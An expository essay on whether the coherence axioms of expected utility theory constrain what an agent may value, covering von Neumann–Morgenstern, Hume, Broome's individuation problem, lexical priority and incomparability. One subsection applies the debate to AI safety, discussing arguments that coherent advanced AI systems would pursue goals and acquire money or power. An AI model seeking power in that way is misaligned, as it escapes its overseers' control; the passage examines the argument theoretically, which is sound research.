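# Whether Coherence Requirements on Preferences Constrain What an Agent Can Value

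## Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with its beliefs and desires. Most people who work on it, in economics, philosophy and statistics, start from expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent facing uncertainty prefers the option with the greatest expected value by its own standards. The theory starts from a ranking of options and a few conditions on that ranking, called axioms, rather than from a list of things worth valuing. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of axioms in 1944. Some philosophers think such conditions leave a person free to value almost anything, while others think that consistency, pushed far enough, leads everyone towards the same values.

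### The ranking and its axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who can go on holiday to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Each holiday is an outcome, which is a full description of how things turn out, in whatever detail the theory allows. It therefore includes the weather, the company and anything else that matters to her. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a ticket with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. A guaranteed trip to Bangkok is also a lottery, with all of the probability on one outcome.

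The traveller's preference relation, ≽, is her ranking of these lotteries. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as preferred as Y. She prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. She is indifferent (X ∼ Y) when both hold.

Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, but most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another. Such a judgement explains a choice but is distinct from it. The difference matters because a person who has to choose will choose something even when she has formed no judgement about the options.

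Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The four axioms, for any lotteries X, Y and Z, are then:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. In symbols, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, at the same probability, into two options does not change which one the agent prefers. For every p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
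- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. There are p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Completeness and transitivity together rank all options in a single order, with ties allowed. To illustrate independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether the traveller goes on holiday. If it lands tails, she stays at home whatever she chose, and if it lands heads, she gets the holiday she picked beforehand. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, independence requires her to pick Cardiff here too, because the tails outcome is the same either way. Under continuity, she prefers a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam to Bangkok if Cardiff is nearly certain, but not if the chance of Cardiff is tiny. This rules out any outcome so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it decides every choice. Critics of each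 axiom point to apparently reasonable people who violate it.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that an agent is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, even if one is resolved in two stages and the other in one. The usual list has only four because this condition is treated as part of the idea of a lottery. From here on, an agent is called coherent if its preferences satisfy the four axioms.

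Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent is coherent if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

and X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

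### Measuring utility

Cardiff, the best outcome, is assigned a utility of 1, and Amsterdam, the worst, a utility of 0. We can find Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives her Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the ticket at p = 0.95 and Bangkok at p = 0.5, and at some probability in between, say 0.75, she is indifferent. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and since she ranks Bangkok level with it, u(Bangkok) = 0.75. If a 0.1 chance of Cardiff had been enough to make her indifferent, u(Bangkok) would be 0.1, only slightly above Amsterdam.

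The method also works for outcomes better or worse than both endpoints, as Schwarz explains. Suppose the agent likes Dakar more than Cardiff. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Dakar or Amsterdam, then 1 = 0.5 × u(Dakar) + 0.5 × 0, so Dakar has utility 2. Suppose also that she likes a week in bed with flu less than Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Amsterdam for certain and a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of flu, then 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(flu), so the flu has utility −4.

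The method assumes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility to work out her utilities. This assumption can be false, so the method is less circular than it looks. Someone might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and still prefer a guaranteed Bangkok to every ticket that carries any risk of Amsterdam. No value of p would make that person indifferent, so the method can't assign Bangkok a utility. The axioms are exactly the conditions under which the search for p succeeds and the resulting utilities match all of the agent's other preferences.

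Two new tickets for the original three cities show why they match. One gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The other gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so by independence she can swap that gamble for Bangkok in the first ticket without making the ticket better or worse. The first ticket then gives a 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Both tickets now offer the same two prizes, so she prefers the 40% ticket because it has the better odds. The general proof likewise reduces every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. The converse is easier to prove, because anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

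The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was a convention. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, three quarters of the way up again, and every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. Any rescaling of this kind (multiply by a positive number, then add a constant) leaves the ranking of all lotteries as it was. Other changes do not, even if they keep the holidays themselves in order. Squaring the utilities is an example:

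| Option | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 60% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam (expected value) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

In the last column the gamble comes out ahead of Bangkok, and the traveller prefers Bangkok. So squared utilities misdescribe her.

Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different units, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the relative sizes of gaps are the same on both scales. Likewise, the traveller's gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on either utility scale. At the start of the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that choices could reveal more than a ranking from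 better to worse. Choices between lotteries also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps, at least if the agent is coherent.

### What the numbers represent

The word "utility" suggests pleasure or usefulness, and in earlier versions of the theory it meant something similar. Buchak's *Decision Theory*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, begins the history with Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at the average sum of money it would pay. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which he took to rise with the logarithm of a person's wealth. He used the same formula for everybody. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function applies to outcomes of any kind, and its shape depends on the agent's own preferences rather than on a fixed formula.

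The axioms therefore allow caution about money. Someone who prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150 goes against Pascal's rule, since the gamble is also worth $100 on average, but she is still coherent. Her preference follows if $50 has a utility of 0, $150 a utility of 1 and $100 any utility above one half.

Utility also doesn't have to track enjoyment. If the traveller puts Cardiff first because her brother is ill there, Cardiff still gets a utility of 1, even if she fully expects that she would have a better time in Bangkok. The number records where Cardiff stands in her preferences, whatever her reasons. It doesn't imply that Cardiff is good or that she is right to want to go, and it can't be used to compare how strongly she and someone else want to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who agree on every lottery, and so can be given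 the same utility function, though one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other thinks it the best of a bad lot.

Theorists disagree about whether utility corresponds to anything in the mind. Some define it from preferences and regard it as a convenient summary of them. Others think that people have desires of definite strengths, which exist independently of preferences, and that preferences are evidence of them. Buchak points out that this second view needs an extra principle to link utility to desire. Satisfying the axioms guarantees that the agent maximises the expectation of some function, but not that this function matches the strengths of the agent's desires.

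### Ramsey and Savage

The traveller's tickets have their probabilities printed on them, but most real decisions come without stated probabilities. Frank Ramsey had dealt with this harder case in 1926, eighteen years before von Neumann and Morgenstern published. His method for measuring degrees of belief, which Bradley summarises in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, starts with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself and considers as likely as not. An example is a coin landing heads, if the agent is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning the same prize on tails. Gambles on that proposition measure how much the agent wants various things, and those values can then be used to work out the agent's other degrees of belief. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket that pays Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and Amsterdam if it does not.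 If she does not care about the rain itself, then she believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain. Ramsey did not give a full proof, which may be why his version had less influence.

Leonard Savage supplied a complete theory in 1954. He replaced lotteries with acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. His example was a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing if the egg is rotten. Breaking it makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the omelette if it is bad. Savage proved that an agent's preferences over acts, if they satisfy his axioms, determine a single probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. Such an agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from these two functions.

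Several of Savage's axioms closely resemble the four. The first combines completeness and transitivity, and the "sure-thing principle" plays the role of independence: when two acts lead to the same outcome in some state, the agent can ignore that state in choosing between them. Others separate belief from desire, for instance by requiring that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Savage also required that there be at least two acts between which the agent is not indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as arguably not a requirement of rationality, but something he needed in order to infer beliefs from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list has no such requirement. An agent who is indifferent between everything satisfies all four of their axioms, with the same utility for every outcome, so coherence does not require an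 agent to care about anything.

### Hume's finger

People often call decision theory Humean because none of the four axioms refers to any particular outcome. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* ("Of the influencing motives of the will"), David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ...". He said the same of accepting one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, and of preferring what one admits is the smaller good for oneself.

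Hume argued that a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason because it does not represent anything. Beliefs represent the world and can get it wrong, whereas anger, like thirst, is a condition a person is in. He allowed that a passion could be called unreasonable in only two cases, when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies with the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious stops longing for it once she learns that it is not.

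Hume did not require that preferences form a consistent set. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes two positions that descend from Hume. An extreme Humean holds only that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but adds that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together, and usually uses the axioms of decision theory to determine which. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) states the moderate position more permissively, as the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable.

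A man who prefers the end of the world to a scratch on his finger can be entirely coherent. Suppose he most prefers an intact world and an unscratched finger, but would choose certain destruction over any gamble between that outcome and the scratch, even at odds of a million to one against the scratch. His preferences then violate continuity. A decision theorist who accepts the axiom can tell him that his preferences do not fit together, but still has no grounds to object to the preference that would horrify everybody else, which is his ranking of the end of the world above a scratch.

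The axioms also don't determine which preference to give up when several conflict. Suppose the traveller still prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but now prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Any two of these preferences are compatible, but all three together violate transitivity. She can restore transitivity by reversing any one of them, and her favourite will be Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam depending on which she reverses. Buchak compares the axioms to the laws of logic, which can reveal a conflict among someone's beliefs whatever the beliefs are about. Whether the beliefs are reasonable given the evidence is a separate question. On some accounts of utility, whether a person's desires track what is good is also a separate question.

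This leaves three questions about the axioms. The first is whether they exclude any values. They don't forbid any outcome, but they restrict the form a ranking can take, and some of what people care about may not fit that form. The second is whether fully coherent agents would have to agree. Under the theorem, each agent has a utility function, but two agents need not have the same one, so an argument for agreement would need a further premise. The third is how much an agent would lose through repair, which means changing some preferences so that the whole set becomes coherent. The traveller can reverse a preference about holidays and hardly notice, but reversing a preference between two things that a person has built a life around may be a real loss.

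## What the theorem leaves open, and why the description of outcomes matters

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also works in reverse. Any utility function belongs to some possible coherent agent, which leaves agents free to value anything.

### Any numbers will do

Take a finite list of outcomes and write any number beside each one, rolling dice to pick the numbers if you like. Now imagine an agent who ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. Her preferences are complete, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. They are transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence takes two lines:

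EU(pX + (1 − p)Z) = p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z)

EU(pX + (1 − p)Z) − EU(pY + (1 − p)Z) = p × [EU(X) − EU(Y)]

The terms with Z cancel and p is positive, so the mixture with X is better than the mixture with Y exactly when X is better than Y. For continuity, suppose EU(X) > EU(Y) > EU(Z). As p increases from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Z increases steadily from EU(Z) to EU(X), and at some value of p it equals EU(Y). Mixtures with a smaller p are worse than Y and mixtures with a larger p are better, as continuity requires.

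No step of the proof depends on what the outcomes are. Suppose a stranger has fallen ill. A benevolent agent wants him to recover, and a cruel agent wants him to die. They might have these utilities:

| Option | Benevolent agent | Cruel agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stranger recovers | 1 | 0 |
| He stays ill | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| He dies | 0 | 1 |
| An operation: 70% chance of recovery, otherwise death (expected utility) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

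The benevolent agent prefers the operation to leaving the stranger ill, while the cruel agent prefers to leave him ill because the operation would probably save him. Each of the cruel agent's utilities is one minus the benevolent agent's, so his ranking of lotteries is the reverse of hers, and he is exactly as coherent as she is. The axioms permit all thirteen possible rankings of three outcomes, counting ties. Showing that the cruel agent is irrational therefore requires a premise beyond the axioms.

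The axioms still seem to constrain both agents in another way. Once the cruel agent has settled how he ranks the three outcomes and how large the gaps between them are, his preferences over lotteries are fixed. But this constraint depends on the list of outcomes, which the proof takes as given.

### Splitting an outcome in two

The traveller whose preferences among the three cities went in a circle could keep all three preferences and become coherent by treating "Cardiff" as more than one outcome.

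Splitting one outcome into two to remove a cycle seems entirely reasonable in an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Hadrien Mamou retells in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and his host eats the other. Given a big apple and an orange, he takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. Given the two apples, he takes the small one out of politeness. He seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one, which is a cycle. But he isn't confused, because taking the big apple is fine when it leaves the host an orange and rude when it leaves her a small apple. If we list these as two outcomes, he ranks the polite big apple first, then the orange, then the small apple, and the rude big apple last.

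The rule for when two descriptions count as different outcomes is known as the individuation of outcomes. John Broome built an argument against moderate Humeans on it, first in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* and then in *Can a Humean be moderate?* His example is a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down a climb and stay in. (Turning it down for Rome strikes him as cultured.) His preferences go in a circle, and we can break it by splitting "home" in two:

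home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

If fear of looking like a coward can excuse Maurice's preferences, almost any feeling might excuse someone else's. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault, though he has no theory about the companies. Herb looks irrational if anyone does, but he can split "Fiat" into two outcomes, depending on the alternative, just as Maurice split "home", and his cycle disappears too.

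The method works for any pattern of choices between two options. We describe each option together with its alternative, so that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are separate outcomes. We then assign an outcome a utility of 1 if the agent picks it and 0 if she turns it down. If she is indifferent, both outcomes get one half. Each outcome belongs to only one choice, so no two choices can conflict. An agent with these utilities satisfies all four axioms, by the proof above.

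Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If people may split outcomes as they please, no combination of choices breaks the rules, so the moderate Humean permits everything that the extreme Humean does. Transitivity is the simplest case, but splitting outcomes can also make the best-known violations of independence, such as the Allais paradox and cases about fairness, consistent with that requirement. The philosopher James Dreier has discussed the same method for continuity.

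### Broome's two remedies

Broome saw two ways to stop this. One is to count two descriptions as different outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier". The other is to let people split outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

The two remedies give the same verdicts. Suppose that Volkswagen merely being an option is not a justifier. If we limit individuation, Herb has only one Fiat outcome, and his preferences form a cycle. If we require indifference instead, he has two Fiat outcomes that he must rank equally, but he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen, so he violates transitivity. Maurice's case depends on the facts about cowardice. If staying at home when he could be climbing really is cowardly, that makes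 it worse, and he may treat it as a separate outcome.

Broome thinks that a Humean can accept neither remedy. A requirement of indifference forbids a particular preference, whatever else the person prefers, and Humeans hold that no preference is irrational in that way. We can apply limits on individuation only if we already know which preferences are rational, even though the limits seem to concern how we count outcomes and not what anyone should want. A Humean thinks that every preference, taken singly, is rational, so for her any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, and the limits exclude nothing. Broome concludes that the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

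### Choices that nobody could face

Dreier replied in 1996 that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after staying home is split into two outcomes. Maurice prefers home instead of Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer home instead of Rome to mountaineering. No one can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home counts as home instead of mountaineering. But he can imagine it, and we can ask whether he would rather stay home than go mountaineering if staying home didn't seem at all cowardly. His preferences are rational if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he had never noticed that they formed a circle.

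Mamou objects that this test can fail people it should pass and pass people it should fail. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she picks home over Rome because going there makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Yet she does not rank staying home after turning down Rome above going to the mountains, so she fails the test. A third character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that, if asked, she would rank the relief of having avoided Rome above skiing. She passes, though that ranking has nothing to do with why her choices go in a circle.

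A defender of Dreier could fairly say that we asked Mauricette the wrong question. The trouble in her case lies with Rome, so we should distinguish Rome with homesickness from Rome without it, and ask whether she would prefer the second to home. She presumably would. Mamou foresees something like this and objects that an agent would then have to check every such imaginary comparison before she could call herself rational. But a standard of rationality can be correct even if it is tedious to apply.

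Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier. Filipović points out that Herb may well have all the imaginary preferences that transitivity requires. He likes Fiat-beside-Renault, so presumably he would rank it above Volkswagen. In that case he satisfies transitivity, but his investment choices are still cyclic. The utilities of 1 and 0 described above guarantee that some set of imaginary preferences matches every pattern of choices. Dreier accepted that no possible behaviour could reveal a violation. He has shown that the axioms constrain what goes on in a person's head, which matters if preferences are judgements rather than choices, but he has not answered Broome's complaint that the axioms don't forbid any pattern of choices.

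### Who decides what is relevant?

Another approach is to ask what the agent cares about. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want things for their properties. A man may want to see a film tonight but also know that going would disappoint his mother. The same evening attracts him under one description and repels him under another. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on an account of which outcomes are the same. He also concluded that this account should refer to the properties that motivate people, and that we must get it from our everyday understanding of one another. On this view, Maurice may count "home" as two outcomes because staying in is cowardly on one occasion and not on another.

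The proposal fits Maurice well, but "being on offer beside Volkswagen" is also a property, and it motivates Herb. We could exclude properties that consist only in what else is on offer, but Filipović answers this too, by supposing Herb believes that Italian shares will do badly against German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Herb's reason is now about history, but it happens to matter only when both companies are on the list, and it is no better than his old reason.

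Mamou tries to defend the moderate Humean by separating the question of how to describe outcomes from the question of whether preferences are coherent. Decision theorists, he argues, always assume that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball assumes that you care only about the money. If you also enjoyed the sight of a red ball, the colour would belong in the outcomes. Maurice therefore cannot claim that the list with one "home" and the list with two are both complete. He is irrational if the short list is complete, but coherent if the long one is. Mamou leaves the choice between the lists to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out. The moderate Humean makes a claim only about preferences under a given description, so she need not reject limits on which outcomes count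 as different, and Broome's argument fails where it assumes she must.

Mamou gives the example of an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die, although the odds and the numbers of deaths are the same in both choices. Psychologists usually treat this as inconsistency. The preferences are inconsistent only if "200 live" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, and Mamou thinks the axioms can't settle whether they do.

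Moving to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may not settle the question. In his theory, people have preferences between propositions, and a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose home without cowardice has a desirability of 1, Rome 0.7, mountaineering 0.4 and home with cowardice 0. If staying home is as likely as not to involve cowardice, plain "home" has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, between Rome and mountaineering. The coarse and fine descriptions are then consistent, and it seems to follow that Maurice ought to choose Rome over home. Mamou replies that Maurice never evaluated plain "home". He understood the offer as home without cowardice when the alternative was Rome, and as home with cowardice when the alternative was mountaineering. Reading more into an offer than its words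 contain may be a misunderstanding, but it isn't irrational.

Mamou's division of labour stops people from changing the description after the fact. But it does little to exclude Herb, who cares which alternatives Fiat is compared with and would list it twice from the start. To exclude him, the theory of representation would need a rule that his reason doesn't count, and a Humean would then have to explain where that rule came from. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at this earlier stage, which is where the moderate Humean now has to answer Broome's problem.

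Filipović thinks that any attempt to restrict how outcomes are individuated will run into this difficulty. If the agent's own interests decide what counts as a difference, almost everyone's preferences will count as coherent. If something else decides, we need a theory of which concerns are legitimate, and that theory will be hard to apply. Suppose Maurice prefers visiting the mountains to staying home because at home he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused to visit some. On Broome's view, we must know whether feeling silly changes how good the outcome is, and it is hard to decide that without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably mind.

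Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes, and identifies them with things that a person can have whatever the alternatives were. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different outcomes, but staying at home is the same outcome whatever else Maurice could have done. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović accepts that he may still be rational. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one that comes along. This gives the axioms definite content again, but it also means that not everyone is required to obey them.

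### Preferences that track real value

Broome's remedies rely on facts about what is good. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood argues that the axioms themselves are plausible only for an agent whose preferences follow such facts. He considers whether the mental state of preferring could be liking one thing more than another, choosing it over the other, or judging it better.

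Likings don't have to form a ranking. A person can enjoy a friend's wit and dislike his callousness, and so like his company both more and less than an evening alone, without being irrational. Choices raise a different problem, because what a reasonable person chooses depends on what else is available. Suppose a woman can choose between two very different careers, one in the army and one in the church, and neither is better than the other. She regards both as eligible. Now add a second army post that is identical except that it pays $500 more. She rules out the worse-paid army post, since a plainly better version of it is available, but the church remains eligible. If preferring is choosing, she has come to prefer the church to the original army post merely because a third job appeared. Assigning each career a single fixed utility cannot account for her choices in both situations.

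The obvious repair is to count a career as a different outcome depending on what else was on offer, but Wedgwood thinks the theorem's proof then fails. The proof derives utilities from preferences between lotteries, so it needs every outcome to appear in lotteries with every other outcome. If "home instead of Rome" can exist only in a choice against Rome, most of those lotteries are impossible, and the agent has nothing to rank. Dreier's imaginary choices avoid this problem if an agent can have preferences over lotteries that could never take place. Savage's theory already requires something similar, since it includes acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, and such acts are rare in real life. Someone who splits outcomes this finely can therefore keep the theorem, but only by basing it on preferences that no choice could express.

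The remaining possibility is that preferences are judgements of value. But preferring A to B can't just mean thinking that A is probably better. Someone might think that A is probably slightly better than B, but that if B is better, it is far better, in which case she should choose B. Wedgwood says she should be guided by the expected goodness of each option. If she gives equal credence to an option's having goodness 0 and its having goodness 10, its expected goodness is 5. Rankings by expected goodness automatically satisfy the coherence conditions, just as rankings by any other expected quantity do. But these rankings are based on goodness, so we no longer need utility as a measure of preference, and we have abandoned the Humean picture, in which rational choice starts from whatever the agent happens to want.

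Wedgwood makes a strong case that ordinary likings and choices need not obey the axioms, but his alternative raises two difficulties. First, to deal with the careers example, he allows that the relevant kind of goodness, which he calls "choiceworthiness", sometimes gives only a partial ranking and that it changes with the options available. He objected to choice for having these same features. He can accept them here because he doesn't need a single utility function, but then even preferences that track value perfectly would not satisfy all four axioms across different situations. Second, an agent who believed that suffering is good and ranked lotteries by expected suffering would be as coherent as anyone. To exclude her, Wedgwood must say that her belief is irrational, which is a claim about evidence and value that does not follow from the axioms.

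José Luis Bermúdez raises a more practical worry about treating the axioms as a theory of what is better instead of what people prefer. According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks such a theory could assess choices but not guide them, because people cannot use the betterness relation itself in their practical reasoning.

### The same problem in the debate about AI

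Some writers on AI safety have taken coherence theorems to imply that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied with a construction much like the one that rescues Herb. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

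U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility whatever the policy is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. A robot with its motors wired to a random number generator is another example. Neither has a goal in any ordinary sense, and neither would try to acquire money or power. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that he overlooks an important link between coherence and goals. Establishing that link requires a further assumption about what the agent cares about or where it came from.

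Shah's utility function is defined over whole histories, which is the finest way to individuate outcomes, since no two occasions ever share one. If utility may depend only on the state of the world at the end, many policies no longer qualify as maximizing utility. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who has an onion pizza and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, another cent to swap that for mushroom, and a third to get back to onion. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used this sort of cycle to show how incoherent preferences waste money, an argument known as a money pump. Byrnes supposes instead that the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. In that case he spent the three cents on something he wanted, though he would have wasted them if he had been trying to get a better pizza.

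## Values that the axioms rule out

The pizza customer is coherent if his outcomes include the waiter's trips to the kitchen. But if we fix the list of outcomes in advance, the axioms rule out some ways of valuing things, several of which have able defenders.

### Absolute priority

Many of us would give any number of people a mild headache rather than kill one innocent person. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. According to *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025), Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obviously true that lives come before headaches. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives other examples. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Derek Parfit suggested that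 no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

Giving the prevention of deaths absolute priority over the prevention of headaches can violate continuity. Let X be a day on which nothing goes wrong, Y a day on which someone has a headache, and Z a day on which an innocent person dies. Since X ≻ Y ≻ Z, continuity requires that X with a small enough chance of Z be better than Y. Someone who won't accept any chance of a death to prevent a headache violates this requirement, because every mixture of X and Z carries some chance of a death.

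A person can satisfy continuity and still prefer any number of headaches to one death when the outcomes are certain. She might give n headaches a utility of −(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which never falls below −1, and a death a utility of −2. The twentieth headache would then lower her utility by only about a millionth, though the twentieth sufferer is in as much pain as the first. She would also accept a one-in-10-million chance of killing somebody to prevent a single headache.

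If every headache counts equally, then however low a finite utility we assign to a death, enough headaches will add up to something worse. Assigning death an infinitely low utility causes a different problem. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction, another has a 1% chance, and the third has almost none. Minus infinity multiplied by any of these chances is still minus infinity, so the doctor would have no reason to pick the safest drug.

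Melvin Hausner found a better solution in 1954, described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). He proved that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms, whether or not they satisfy continuity, still ranks lotteries by expected utility, except that each utility is a list of numbers and the agent compares the lists in dictionary order. Suppose a death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and almost (0, 0), and the doctor picks the last. A million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks above one death. Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had seen that utilities might work this way. Herzberg thinks military decisions often have this structure, since a commander may risk nearly everything to win a war and may risk all of his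 supplies to save his soldiers.

But under dictionary order, headaches matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk of death, which almost never happens in ordinary life. Smith asks whether you may drive to the pharmacy for a friend who feels a headache coming on, if the trip has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. Dictionary order forbids the drive, even if a billion people need the painkillers.

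Huemer argues that every way of dealing with such risks is bad. If no risk is acceptable, courts can never punish anybody, because no verdict is certain. If the priority applies only to certainties, it will never affect a decision. A threshold avoids both results but makes the right choice depend on how we group our actions. Suppose masterpieces take priority over welfare whenever the chance of producing one exceeds the threshold. You can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists or spend the money on poverty relief. If each artist's chance is just below the threshold, each gift is a mistake on its own, but the two gifts together are the right choice because the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above it.

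Smith still defends a kind of threshold. If we ignore any outcome less likely than one in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy is permissible. But he warns that such a rule is unstable. Suppose one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned. If "the friend takes pill 1", "the friend takes pill 2" and so on are separate outcomes, each falls below the threshold, and we would ignore them all. He proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal instead of those that are merely improbable.

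The pharmacy case is a strong argument for continuity, since nearly everyone would make the drive. It doesn't count against people who give life priority only when the results are certain. They can use the bounded utilities above, if they can accept that each further headache counts for less than the one before.

### Goods without a ranking

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose that after months of thought he prefers neither. Philosophers can check whether he is indifferent with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better, for example by offering him a warmer coat if he joins. If he ranked the two options equally, the coat would make him prefer joining. But he is as torn as before, so he was not indifferent.

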